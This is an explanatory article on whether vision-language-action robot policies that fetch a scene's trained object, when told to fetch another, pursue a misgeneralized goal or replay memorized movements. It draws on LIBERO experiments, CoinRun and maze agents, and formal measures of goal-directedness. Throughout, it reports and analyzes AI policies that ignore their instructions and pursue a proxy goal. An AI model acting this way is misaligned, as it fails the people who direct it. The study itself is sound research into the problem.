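# Do Robot Policies That Ignore Their Instructions Pursue a Wrong Goal or Replay Memorized Behavior?

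## How a robot policy can succeed without using its instruction

A vision-language-action policy, or VLA, is a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Developers build VLAs so that one robot can do many tasks depending on the instruction. Since 2025, several research groups have reported that VLAs often do the task paired with a scene in the training data (the scene's trained task) even when instructed to do a different one.

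*Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence, controls a simulated robot arm. The scene contains six groceries, including tomato sauce and barbecue sauce. In training, this scene always came with the instruction to pick up the tomato sauce and place it in the basket. When the researchers change the instruction to name the barbecue sauce and leave every object in place, the arm still picks up the tomato sauce. The barbecue sauce is in view and within reach, and the training data include demonstrations of fetching it in another scene.

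This episode can be explained in two ways. Training may have given the policy the goal of fetching the tomato sauce, which it now pursues competently although nobody asked for it. AI safety researchers call this kind of failure goal misgeneralization. Alternatively, the network may have stored a movement that it produces when a certain image appears, without having any goal. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) give the second explanation for similar failures, which they attribute to rote memorization of action sequences and scene layouts. The two cases look the same to an onlooker because the gripper closes on the tomato sauce in both.

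Either could come about because of how people train and test these policies.

### From images and words to movements

Most VLAs are built from a vision-language model, a network already trained to relate images and text. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), a report on a later Physical Intelligence model, describes the usual arrangement. At each decision, the network receives images from one or more cameras, the current position of the robot's joints, and the instruction. It returns an action chunk, a short sequence of future movement commands. The robot carries out part of the chunk, and the network then uses new camera images to compute the next one. In π0.5 and its relatives, a smaller attached network called the action expert produces the chunk by refining random numbers step by step into commands.

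In the simulated scene above, the images come from one camera facing the robot's workspace and one on its wrist. Each command is seven numbers that specify how the gripper should shift and turn, and whether it should open or close. The commands don't include the name of any object, and "fetching the tomato sauce" is how observers describe a series of them.

Developers train the network by behavior cloning, in which it learns to reproduce the actions in recorded demonstrations. A person steers the robot through a task by remote control while a computer logs the images and the commands. Training then adjusts the network so that, given a logged image and instruction, its output comes closer to the logged command. Training does not reward the network for getting the sauce into the basket, although the simulator checks for that outcome so that researchers can score the policy.

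The last stage of training is usually fine-tuning, in which an already trained network is trained further on a smaller, more specific dataset. According to Ai and colleagues, earlier VLAs often needed it to perform even their trained instructions fluently. Fine-tuning also ties scenes to tasks. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that any scene allows many tasks, while the fine-tuning data demonstrate only a few of them. The other tasks may occur in the earlier, broader training, but the network gets no demonstrations of them in that particular scene. Fang and colleagues suspect that the volume of visual input adds to the problem, since an instruction enters the network as a few dozen units and the images as hundreds or thousands.

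### The LIBERO benchmark

Much of the evidence on this question comes from a single simulation benchmark, *LIBERO*. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) built it to study lifelong learning, which is how a robot can learn new tasks in sequence without forgetting old ones. It contains 130 household manipulation tasks, with 50 human demonstrations of each. VLA researchers now use it as a general test of skill and mostly report results on four suites of ten tasks each.

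In LIBERO-Object, the source of the barbecue-sauce case, every task is to put one grocery item in a basket, and each of the ten scenes has its own target item. In LIBERO-Spatial, every task is to put a bowl on a plate. Each scene has two identical bowls and the instruction specifies one by its location, but the layout changes from task to task. LIBERO-Long contains longer tasks with several stages. In all three suites, someone who had watched the demonstrations could tell from the starting scene what the robot was about to do.

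In LIBERO-Goal, by contrast, all ten tasks start with the same objects in the same places. *VITA-VLA* (2025), a paper on training VLAs, lists tasks that include opening the middle drawer of a cabinet, turning on the stove, pushing a plate to the front of the stove, putting a wine bottle on a rack, and putting a bowl on the stove, on the plate or on top of the cabinet. Only the instruction tells the policy which of the ten tasks to do from this starting scene.

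The standard LIBERO evaluation does little to reveal whether a policy relies on the scene alone. Zhou and colleagues observe that a test task reuses the instruction, objects, surroundings and success condition of a training task, and changes only the starting positions, by amounts too small to notice by eye.

### Why the training loss need not penalize ignoring the instruction

Write o for what the robot observes, l for the instruction and a for the demonstrated action. Behavior cloning looks for a policy π that makes the demonstrated actions probable, so it minimizes the average of −log π(a | o, l) over the demonstrations. (Some VLAs minimize a close substitute, which does not affect the argument.) The best possible policy reproduces the conditional probabilities in the data, p(a | o, l). Suppose that each observation in the data occurs with only one instruction. Anyone who knows o then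 already knows l, and being told l adds nothing:

p(a | o, l) = p(a | o)

A policy that reads only the image can therefore reach exactly the same loss as a policy that also reads the instruction.

When the image does not settle the instruction completely, ignoring the instruction has a price, and information theory gives its size. The lowest loss open to an image-only policy exceeds the lowest loss open to a policy with both inputs by I(l; a | o), the amount that the action reveals about the instruction once the image is known. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, use the fact that this quantity has a ceiling:

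I(l; a | o) = H(l | o) − H(l | a, o) ≤ H(l | o)

Here H(l | o) is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the image. If it is zero, a policy can ignore the instruction without performing any worse.

LIBERO-Object has ten scenes with one task each, so 50 demonstrations per task make 500 in total. Every demonstration recorded in the tomato-sauce scene has the tomato-sauce instruction. One policy could find the object named in the instruction and reach for it, while another could recognize the scene and make the reach demonstrated there. Both would produce the same outputs on all 500 demonstrations and therefore have the same loss, so further training on these data would not favor the policy that uses the instruction. The two would act differently if given the barbecue-sauce instruction in the tomato-sauce scene, but that combination never occurs in the data, so it doesn't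 affect the training loss.

Other policies fit the same 500 demonstrations. One would move the arm to where the named object stood in training, without checking that the object is still there. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, call this an instruction shortcut. They distinguish it from a scene shortcut, in which the arm goes to the same place whatever the instruction. The training loss permits both, and they find that different VLAs take different shortcuts. In their trials π0.5 mostly showed the instruction shortcut, but in those of Jiang and colleagues it mostly kept to the scene's trained task. Because the instruction shortcut still uses the object's name, "ignoring the instruction" describes only some of these failures.

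LIBERO-Goal puts ten tasks in one scene. At the first moment the image is practically the same for all ten, and the instruction is one of ten equally common sentences, so H(l | o) = log 10, or about 2.3 in natural-log units. Suppose, for simplicity, that each task begins with a different movement. A policy that reads the instruction can give the right movement a probability of 1, for a loss of −log 1 = 0. The best an image-only policy can do is give each movement a probability of 1/10, for a loss of −log(1/10), again about 2.3. Training therefore strongly favors using the instruction. An image-only policy that picks among the ten movements at random, or always makes the same one, will complete about one task in ten.

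The real LIBERO-Goal requires the instruction somewhat less often than this sketch suggests. Three of its tasks begin with grasping the bowl, and among those three the instruction makes no difference until the bowl is in the gripper. Once the arm has set off toward the stove, the image shows which task is underway. The policy therefore needs the instruction only at the few moments when the tasks' paths divide.

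Even at those moments, the policy only needs to tell ten sentences apart to minimize the loss, and arbitrary labels would work as well. In 2023, Liu and colleagues replaced the task descriptions with strings such as "Task 5" and found no statistically significant difference in learning, using policies much smaller than today's VLAs. But they ran that comparison on LIBERO-Long, where the scene largely identifies the task, so their policies may not have relied much on either kind of text.

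### Training a policy with no instructions at all

Lian and colleagues tested this account by training a VLA built on the vision-language model Qwen3-VL with the instructions masked, so it could not learn to use them. They ran it on 24 tasks from RoboCasa, a benchmark of simulated kitchen chores, with 50 trials per task. It succeeded in 44.6% of trials, compared with 47.8% for the same design trained with instructions.

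With 1,200 trials on each side, the difference of 3.2 points has a standard error of about two points, so it is hard to distinguish from no difference. The gaps were larger on some individual tasks. The model without instructions did worse at moving an object from a plate to a bowl (26% against 60%) but better at putting a bottle in a cabinet and closing it (70% against 46%). Even the model with instructions failed more than half the time overall, and if many of those failures were fumbled grasps, they would mask some of the benefit of knowing what to grasp.

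The same team's LIBERO results do not have that weakness, because the ordinary model nearly always succeeds there. They also show the contrast that the argument from the loss predicts. The table shows them alongside a related experiment by Fang and colleagues, who took three VLAs trained in the usual way and removed the instruction only at test time. Two of the three, π0 (the predecessor of π0.5) and OpenVLA-OFT, are other widely used VLAs.

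| LIBERO suite | Does the scene identify the task? | Trained with instructions (Lian and colleagues) | Trained without | OpenVLA-OFT, instruction removed at test (Fang and colleagues) | π0, removed at test | π0.5, removed at test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Yes | 97.8% | 90.2% | 83.2% | 28.0% | 68.2% |
| Object | Yes | 98.8% | 99.6% | 98.2% | 26.8% | 56.6% |
| Long | Yes | 92.0% | 86.0% | 85.0% | 15.6% | 71.6% |
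| Goal | No | 97.4% | 9.8% | 10.0% | 3.4% | 10.2% |

On LIBERO-Object, the model that had never received an instruction did as well as the one that had. On LIBERO-Goal, its success rate fell to 9.8%, almost exactly the 10% expected of a policy that uses only the image. OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 scored within half a point of that figure when run without instructions.

Masking instructions during training shows that a policy can do without them. The three columns on the right are more informative about whether a policy trained with instructions uses them. Without instructions, OpenVLA-OFT lost almost nothing on LIBERO-Object, but π0 dropped from 98.8% to 26.8%, so something in π0's behavior depended on the text even where the scene would have been enough. Part of the drop may reflect an unfamiliar input, since a policy trained with instructions has little or no experience of an empty one. Still,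 π0's result counts against Lian and colleagues' claim that when the image determines the instruction, theory prevents a model from learning any further dependence of action on language. The bound supports a weaker claim, that the loss does not reward learning such a dependence. A network may still depend on language because of its earlier training or because its weights serve many scenes at once.

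The result also depends on the training data. Lian and colleagues trained on BridgeDataV2 and Fractal, two large collections of real robot recordings with far more varied scenes. The model without instructions reached an action loss of 0.13, and the model with them reached 0.08. The first loss is more than 50% higher, which suggests that in these recordings the instruction carries information that the image lacks. Lian and colleagues, however, call the two losses comparable and take them as a sign that visual shortcuts exist even in varied data. On SimplerEnv, a simulated test whose scenes look quite different from the recordings, the model without instructions almost never succeeded, while the ordinary model succeeded 55.2% of the time. Based on the bound, they recommend that future datasets include more scenes in which several tasks are possible, so that H(l | o) stays well above zero.

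The argument from the loss also applies to the two readings of the barbecue-sauce episode. A network that relies on the scene must still turn images into commands. It could locate the tomato sauce in each new image and move toward it, wherever the sauce is, or it could replay a stored path that starts from a familiar view. In the training scenes, the sauce hardly moves from one demonstration to the next, so both methods would produce nearly the same commands and nearly the same loss.

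## What counts as goal misgeneralization

Later work on goal misgeneralization usually cites two definitions. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) defines it for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as it can. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives a broader definition that covers any learning system. Both papers mostly study agents in simple simulated worlds, where it is easy to see what the agent is heading for. Anyone applying either definition to a VLA must first decide what several of the definition's terms refer to.

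### The experiments that fixed the idea

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left end of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Software generates the levels, so the agent keeps meeting new ones. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on a version in which the coin was always at the far right end, next to a wall. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. They then tested the agents on levels where the coin was placed randomly. The agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin. In a replication, Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible and found that the agent's score barely changed, which suggests that it had only been touching the coin by accident.

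"Go to the wall" and "move right" describe this behavior equally well. To separate the two, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the character could walk through. In all 114 episodes in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), an earlier account of the work, calls "move right" an action space proxy, meaning a simple rule about which moves to make, with no particular object to look for. The best-known example of a wrong goal is therefore close to a habit, but it differs from replay because the agent times its jumps to obstacles in levels it has never seen.

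Langosco and colleagues also varied how often the coin appeared in a random place during training, and found that doing so in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure. adamShimi, a commenter on the 2021 post, estimated a threefold reduction. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) cites the result as showing that 2% prevents the failure, which is too strong for a threefold reduction. In that paper's own grid mazes, agents trained in the standard way needed about 10% of levels to be of this kind in two mazes and 1% in a third.

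They also prove why a small share of levels that distinguish the goals may not be enough to rule out the proxy. If α is the share of training levels in which the intended goal and the proxy goal call for different behavior, and rewards are scaled so that each level is worth at most 1, then a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere averages at most α below the best possible reward. When α ≤ ε, training that can stop at any policy within ε of the best possible average can stop at this one. In LIBERO-Object, α is zero for the goals "fetch what the instruction names" and "fetch this scene's trained target", because every demonstration achieves both.

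In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went for the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding cases in which it had to pass through the red line to reach the gem). Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization only on the assumption that the designers wanted the agent to collect lines, and nothing in the training favored lines over yellow objects.

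Brown and Young (2026) found a different pattern in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 agents to find colored shapes in mazes, and shape generally mattered more than color. They then had each agent choose between pairs drawn from 24 objects and scored every object based on those choices. In about 90% of the pairs left out of the scoring, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. Such consistency over many choices is better evidence of a goal than a single preference for a gem over a line.

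The main example in Shah and colleagues' paper is an agent, trained by another team, that moves through a simulated 3D landscape and has to visit colored spheres in an order it does not know at the start. During training, an expert bot often visits the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learns to follow it. Shah and colleagues replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always takes a wrong order. The agent followed it around the obstacles from sphere to sphere, was penalized repeatedly, and scored far worse than a policy that moves at random. Its inputs include its past rewards, so it had the information it needed to stop following the anti-expert. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck in one spot. They count following the anti-expert as goal misgeneralization and getting stuck as a capability failure.

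### Langosco and colleagues' definition

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization for cases where designers train an agent to maximize a reward R and then deploy it where some aspect of the environment has changed. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the agent now earns little of that reward because it "continues to act capably yet appears to optimize a different reward". They call R the intended objective and the other reward the behavioral objective.

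To make "appears to optimize" precise, they use a method from Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*. An observer can describe any system as a device, by giving a rule that turns its inputs into outputs, or as an agent, by giving the function that it optimizes. (The second description is a version of Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which predicts a system by treating it as having beliefs and goals.) The method compares how well the two kinds of description predict a trajectory τ, the record of what the system observed and did:

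p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) η_dev(d)

The first sum, the agent mixture, runs over a list of candidate reward functions R. For each one, p_agt(τ | R) is the probability that an agent seeking R would produce the trajectory τ, and η_agt(R) is the weight the observer gives R before seeing any behavior. The second sum, the device mixture, does the same for a list of candidate devices d. The weights in each sum add to 1, so a longer list leaves less weight for each candidate.

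A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if, in the changed environment, its reward is low and p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ) on average over its trajectories. If the observer starts with even odds, the probability that the system is an agent is p_agt(τ) / (p_agt(τ) + p_dev(τ)).

Whether a system is classified as an agent or a device depends on which goals and rules are on the lists. Orseau and colleagues steered a triangle around a grid with four colored balloons, which were the only goals on their list. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the agent mixture came out more probable. When it moved along the walls, the device mixture came out far more probable, because the rule "turn right when there is a wall in front" predicts the moves. Those moves could also be explained by a goal of avoiding walls, but that goal was not on the list. For this reason, they describe the resulting probability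 as subjective. They consider a thermostat a borderline case, since the rule "start heating when it is too cold" and the goal "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple.

Langosco and colleagues tried the method on a 20-by-20 grid. Their list of goals covered every accessible square, including the one where the goal had been in training. Their devices could react only to the type of cell directly ahead and the direction of the last move. The four policies below are scripted examples, and a smaller number means the mixture predicted the trajectories better.

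| What the policy does | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks to the goal in its training place | 5.7 | 20.8 | Agent |
| Goal moved: walks to the goal's old place | 14.1 | 30 | Agent |
| Start moved: wanders at random, and follows the memorized path if it comes across it | 72 | 69 | Device |
| Goal moved: walks to the goal's new place | 10.5 | 30.5 | Agent |

The second row is their model of goal misgeneralization, and the third is replay, which they class as a capability failure. The method can separate the two because the starting position changes. From the original start, a memorized path and a newly planned shortest path to the old place could be the same sequence of moves, in which case the formula would classify them the same way. A robot test that starts the arm where it started in training has this problem.

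The researchers computed the mixtures only for this grid. For CoinRun and the mazes, they watched the agents and proposed a goal that fit the behavior. They acknowledge that it is hard to choose good weights for candidate goals and that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. No one is likely to do the full calculation for a VLA, but a small example shows what it would depend on.

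### A worked example with ten places

Suppose an object can stand in any of ten places on a table. In training it always stood in the same one, the old place. Take one device, "reach to the old place", and one goal, "reach the object". Each hypothesis gives a probability of 0.9 to its favored place and splits the remaining 0.1 evenly among the other nine, so each of those gets 1/90. (Orseau and colleagues treat imperfect agents in the same way: an agent takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks among the rest. Here ε is 0.1.)

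Now move the object and run ten trials. In eight of them the arm reaches to the old place, and in two it reaches to the object. The probability of this sequence is

- under the device: 0.9⁸ × (1/90)² ≈ 5.3 × 10⁻⁵
- under the goal: 0.9² × (1/90)⁸ ≈ 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁶

Each reach to the old place favors the device by a factor of 0.9 ÷ (1/90) = 81, and each reach to the object favors the goal by the same factor. With eight reaches to the old place and two to the object, the net factor is 81⁶, or about 2.8 × 10¹¹, in favor of the device.

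If the object stays where it was in training, the robot is most likely to reach there under both hypotheses. Every reach is then equally probable under both, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1 however many trials the researchers run, and success on training layouts gives no evidence for either hypothesis over the other.

The factor of 2.8 × 10¹¹ in favor of the device depends on a short list of goals. Langosco and colleagues counted every square as a possible goal, and we can similarly add "reach the old place" as a second goal here. This goal predicts the same reaches as the device, so it also gives them a probability of 5.3 × 10⁻⁵. If the two goals share the weight equally, the agent mixture gives about half that probability, and the device's advantage falls to a factor of 2, which comes only from splitting the weight. If both lists include all ten places and the list of goals also includes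 "reach the object", there are eleven goals and ten devices, and the ratio is about 1.1. Adding a few more devices would then make the ratio favor the agent, without any change in the robot's behavior.

The ten trials show that the arm was mostly not aiming for the object. They cannot show whether it was pursuing the old location as a goal or replaying a memorized movement, because both hypotheses predict the same endpoints. Telling them apart requires a situation in which they predict different movements, such as the changed starting position in the grid.

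### Shah and colleagues' definition

Shah and colleagues do without reward functions and mixtures. Their definition uses two terms, each relative to a setting, meaning a range of situations:

- A model is capable of a task in a setting if someone could quickly tune it to do the task well there, compared with training a model from scratch. Tuning may mean rewording the prompt or fine-tuning on a little data. They call this definition provisional.
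- A model's behavior is consistent with a goal in a setting if it already does the corresponding task well there, without any tuning.

Goal misgeneralization occurs if, in the test setting, a model has the capabilities needed for the intended goal, but its behavior is inconsistent with that goal and consistent with another. Shah and colleagues state that the model does not need to represent a goal internally or desire to pursue it.

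They also set three requirements for their examples. The model must behave well in training and badly in the test setting. It must visibly keep clear capabilities in the test setting. It must also have an attributable goal, meaning that it achieves a near-optimal score on some non-trivial task. If trivial tasks counted, every system would meet this last requirement, because any behavior perfectly performs the task "do exactly this".

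Shah and colleagues' definition is stricter than Langosco and colleagues' in requiring that the model also be capable of the intended task in the test setting, but it is much looser in other respects. It includes an image classifier that labels an animal a wolf whenever there is snow in the picture, and Shah and colleagues describe this classifier's misgeneralized goal as detecting snow. Under this definition, relying on an unwanted correlation can be enough to count as having a "wrong goal". Abdel Sadek and colleagues, by contrast, say that goal misgeneralization resembles shortcut learning but emphasizes shortcut reward functions rather than shortcut policies. Robotics researchers who write about visual shortcuts in VLAs usually mean shortcut policies.

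Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) use a stricter definition in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. A system must act optimally for the training objective in the training situations, and in new situations it must act optimally for some other objective while doing very badly on the original one. An arm that reaches to the old place in eight trials out of ten would not qualify. They prove that if two sufficiently different objectives are indistinguishable in the training situations, a training method that may output any optimal agent may output one that pursues the wrong objective. LIBERO-Object has this kind of ambiguity. But the proof covers only systems that optimize something, so it does not help determine whether a policy has a wrong goal or none.

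The distinction matters partly because the two failures may need different fixes. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes a policy that plans with one model of how the world changes and another of how good each outcome is. Improving the world model would probably reduce capability failures, but if the model of good outcomes is biased, it could also make the policy more effective at pursuing the wrong ones. Behavior cloning doesn't build these two models separately, so it is less clear what improving only a VLA's capability would mean.

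### Applying the definitions to a VLA

Both definitions require bad performance in the test setting, and VLAs easily meet this condition. Langosco and colleagues' definition requires a reward. Behavior cloning has none, but the simulator's success check can serve as one. A policy fails that check if it is told to deliver the barbecue sauce and delivers the tomato sauce. Shah and colleagues' definition requires only some way of scoring the model. One of their examples involves no reinforcement learning: a language model learned from ten worked examples in its prompt to evaluate expressions with two unknown variables by requesting each value from the user. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it still requested the value of 6.

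A failed check doesn't show how the robot failed, though, because fetching the wrong sauce and dropping the right one both score zero. Researchers have to record what the robot did. Fang and colleagues count how often the gripper touches the object named in the instruction, and label behavior "Biased" if the robot carries out the original training task. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes tests that check the completion conditions of every task available in the scene to determine which one the robot completed.

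The intended goal also differs: in CoinRun it was always to reach the coin, while for a VLA it is to do whatever the current instruction asks. When a test swaps in another instruction, the correct behavior is clear as long as the task is possible in the scene, but it is not clear when the instruction is empty or meaningless. According to *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026), earlier studies established that policies fine-tuned on LIBERO carry out a default task when given an empty or meaningless instruction. This is a failure if the designers wanted the robot to wait for a usable instruction. If they never decided what it should do, there is no intended goal for it to miss. Tests with swapped instructions therefore fit the definitions better than tests with empty or meaningless ones. However, the same paper notes that policies on LIBERO-Goal do follow the instruction for another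 task in the scene, so they don't meet the condition of bad performance there.

Researchers could test Shah and colleagues' capability condition in the barbecue-sauce case by fine-tuning the policy on a few demonstrations of fetching the barbecue sauce in the tomato-sauce scene, then comparing the number it needs with the number an untrained network needs. π0.5 would probably pass. Its training data include fetching that sauce in another scene, and Jiang and colleagues could still read the requested target from the internal activity of the policies they probed, although the instruction contributed relatively little to the actions. But passing would not count against replay, because a network that stores movements already processes the images and controls the arm, so it could quickly learn one more movement. It is also unclear how quickly a policy must learn to pass. Shah and colleagues call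 this "a thorny question" even for a toy flight-booking program with three adjustable numbers.

Their requirement that the model visibly keep its capabilities is more contested. A policy could grasp the tomato sauce by replaying a memorized movement, since nothing in the scene has moved since training, so a skilled-looking grasp doesn't show that the policy has kept the capability. Evidence from altered scenes is mixed. *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders, 2026) finds that grasping holds up better than choosing the right object, while *From Intention to Execution* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) finds that policies in unfamiliar situations often show coherent intentions but struggle to carry them out.

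The most disputed condition is that the policy's behavior must be consistent with another goal. Suppose that π0.5 reliably fetches the tomato sauce when told to fetch the barbecue sauce. Whether this meets Shah and colleagues' definition depends on the test setting, and whoever applies the definition chooses that setting. If it is the unchanged scene with the new instruction, the policy does the task "fetch the tomato sauce" well, so its behavior is consistent with that goal even if the network only replays a stored path. The same episode can then be both goal misgeneralization and replay. If the setting also includes scenes in which the tomato sauce is somewhere else, a replaying policy misses it and no longer fits the goal, while a policy that locates the sauce still qualifies.

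Langosco and colleagues' definition is more demanding here, because the agent mixture has to predict the policy's behavior better than the device mixture does. In the unchanged scene, the goal "get the tomato sauce into the basket" and the rule "make the movement stored for this scene" predict almost the same trajectory. The result of the comparison therefore depends more on which candidates are in each mixture than on the policy, as it did for the training layouts in the ten-place example.

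### Why the diversity of the training data matters

Langosco and colleagues expect goal misgeneralization only when two conditions hold. First, some proxy must correlate with the intended objective in training but not in the test. The task a policy was trained to do in a scene is such a proxy. Second, the training environment must be diverse enough for the agent to learn robust capabilities. Otherwise, they write, reinforcement learning agents tend to memorize simple action sequences that fail when conditions change.

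For this they cite *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the set of games that includes CoinRun. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on levels that always came in the same order. In most games the agents became competent at the first several levels, but when the levels came in random order, almost nothing they had learned carried over. In a separate experiment without the fixed order, agents needed as many as 10,000 different training levels before they did about as well on new levels as on familiar ones. Langosco and colleagues trained their agents on 100,000 levels.

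LIBERO's fine-tuning data are much narrower. LIBERO-Object has only ten scenes, and Emukpere and colleagues report that the benchmark places objects within regions only 2 to 5 centimeters wide. The numbers of game levels can't be applied directly to LIBERO, because behavior cloning learns from correct examples rather than by trial and error. Still, under Langosco and colleagues' condition, one would expect a policy trained on these data to memorize movements. The main counterargument is that a policy such as π0.5 may bring robust capabilities from its earlier, broader training to a narrow set of scenes.

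Varying where objects are placed also doesn't guarantee a capable policy. When Emukpere and colleagues placed objects at random over the whole table, SmolVLA, a small VLA, grasped the requested one in only 2% of trials, even after training on 100,000 demonstrations.

CoinRun's obstacles and layouts changed constantly during training, which taught the agent to move competently through new levels, but the coin's position never changed, which allowed the agent to learn the wrong goal. LIBERO-Object varies little in either respect. A closer robot counterpart to CoinRun would vary the objects' positions widely during training while still giving each set of objects only one instruction. If the policy learned to find and fetch the usual object wherever it was, and kept doing so when told to fetch another, it would meet the conditions that remain uncertain in the barbecue-sauce case.

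## What it takes for a system to have a goal

Both definitions of goal misgeneralization are based on a policy's behavior. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether behavior is enough to establish that a system has a goal. Some hold that a system has a goal whenever attributing one helps predict what it does. Others require a certain kind of internal state or training history. These views lead to different conclusions about whether a VLA has a goal when it fetches the tomato sauce after being told to fetch the barbecue sauce.

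### Goals as useful predictions

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, summarize Dennett's intentional stance roughly as the view that there is no observer-independent fact about whether a system is a goal-directed agent. On this view, observers can only find out how well describing the system as having beliefs and desires fits its behavior.

Chess shows why it can be useful to describe a system by its goal. Someone could describe a chess program by listing every kind of move they have seen it make. If they have never seen it promote a pawn to a knight, which is rarely a good move, the list gives them no reason to expect it. Someone who assumes the program is trying to win will predict the promotion when it is the best move. People already reason this way about AI agents. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that when an agent books the wrong flight,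 even its operator asks what it was trying to do.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn the idea into a number, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). The agents-and-devices calculation compares goals with rules, while MEG compares one goal with pure chance. The observer first chooses a utility function U, which assigns a score to each outcome. For every average score that a policy could reach, there is a policy that reaches it while otherwise acting as randomly as possible. Together these maximum entropy policies cover every level of competence at pursuing U, so a clumsy system can still count as pursuing it. MEG takes the one that best predicts the real policy π and measures its advantage over a uniform guess:

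MEG_U(π) = max over π′ of E_π [ Σ_D ( log π′(D | Pa_D) − log(1/|dom(D)|) ) ]

Here π′ ranges over the maximum entropy policies for U, and D ranges over the system's decisions. Pa_D is the information available at decision D, and |dom(D)| is the number of options at D.

In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves toward it with probability 0.8. The maximum entropy policy that best predicts the mouse also moves toward the cheese with probability 0.8. The average log-probability of that prediction is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2, or about −0.50, compared with log(1/2), or about −0.69, for a coin flip. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

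The same calculation works for the barbecue-sauce scene if we treat the robot's behavior as one choice among six groceries and suppose testers name each equally often.

| Policy | U: the tomato sauce ends up in the basket | U: the named object ends up in the basket |
|---|---|---|
| Always fetches the tomato sauce | log 6 ≈ 1.79 | 0 |
| Fetches whatever the instruction names | 0 | 1.79 |
| Picks at random | 0 | 0 |

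The first policy scores zero in the last column because it fetches the named object one time in six, the rate expected by chance. The obedient policy scores zero for any utility function that depends only on which object ends up in the basket. MacDermott and colleagues note more generally that an observer can fully appreciate the goal-directedness of systems that take instructions only if the utility function U depends on the instruction.

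Real tests often leave out the trained instruction and name only other objects. The first policy then never fetches the named object, and its score in the last column rises to log 6 − log 5, or about 0.18. The score rises because MEG counts reliably avoiding an outcome as goal-directed, just as much as reliably bringing it about. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such policies a negative score instead.

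A policy that only replays a stored movement would also score 1.79 for the tomato sauce, as long as the sauce stays in its place. If testers shuffled the six groceries among the six places, that policy's score would drop to zero for the sauce and be 1.79 for "whatever stands in the sauce's old place". MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG measures how well a goal predicts behavior only in the situations where the policy runs. They suggest that a true goal might be one that keeps predicting behavior when the situation changes, but they leave that for future work.

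A more basic objection to the intentional stance is that it attributes goals too easily. If the choice of U is flexible enough, every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed toward its own actions, so even replaying a memorized movement would count as pursuing the goal of making that movement. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by choosing outcomes that exclude the system's actions. But they also prove that if some intermediate variables account for the whole connection between a decision and an outcome, the policy scores at least as high for those variables as for the outcome. The gripper's path and the objects' positions together determine what lands in the basket, so a VLA never scores higher for the basket's contents than for the path and positions.

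On the intentional stance, then, the policy has the goal of fetching the tomato sauce to the extent that we can predict more of its behavior by assuming that goal than by assuming it makes the movement it learned for this scene. In the unchanged scene, assuming the goal doesn't help us predict anything more.

### Allowing for what the system can do

A robot may fail to deliver the barbecue sauce because it pursues something else or because it can't grasp the bottle. MEG does not separate the two. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the extent to which a system uses its capabilities toward a given goal:

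GD(π, c, R) = (E[R_π] − E[R_π0]) / (max E[R_πc] − E[R_π0])

R_π is the policy's total reward on the task, R_π0 is the reward of a policy that acts at random, and the maximum is over all policies with the same relevant capabilities c. A policy that fully uses its capabilities scores 1, even if it does the task badly.

Everitt and colleagues estimate the denominator by breaking a task into parts. They asked language models to build the tallest possible two-block tower from three to five simulated blocks. Each measurement was off by about 10%, but the models could measure as often as they liked. In a separate task, the models only had to estimate the height of one block. The researchers used the errors from that task to simulate how tall a tower each model would build if it measured just as carefully in the larger task. Most of the models, tested in March and April 2025, fell short of that height,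 often because they took too few measurements.

Suppose a VLA delivers the barbecue sauce in 90% of trials in the scene where it learned the task, but in only 3% when instructed to deliver it in the tomato-sauce scene. Random joint commands would almost never succeed, so its score for following the instruction is about 0.03/0.90, or 0.03. The policy appears to be able to do what the instruction asks but not to do it.

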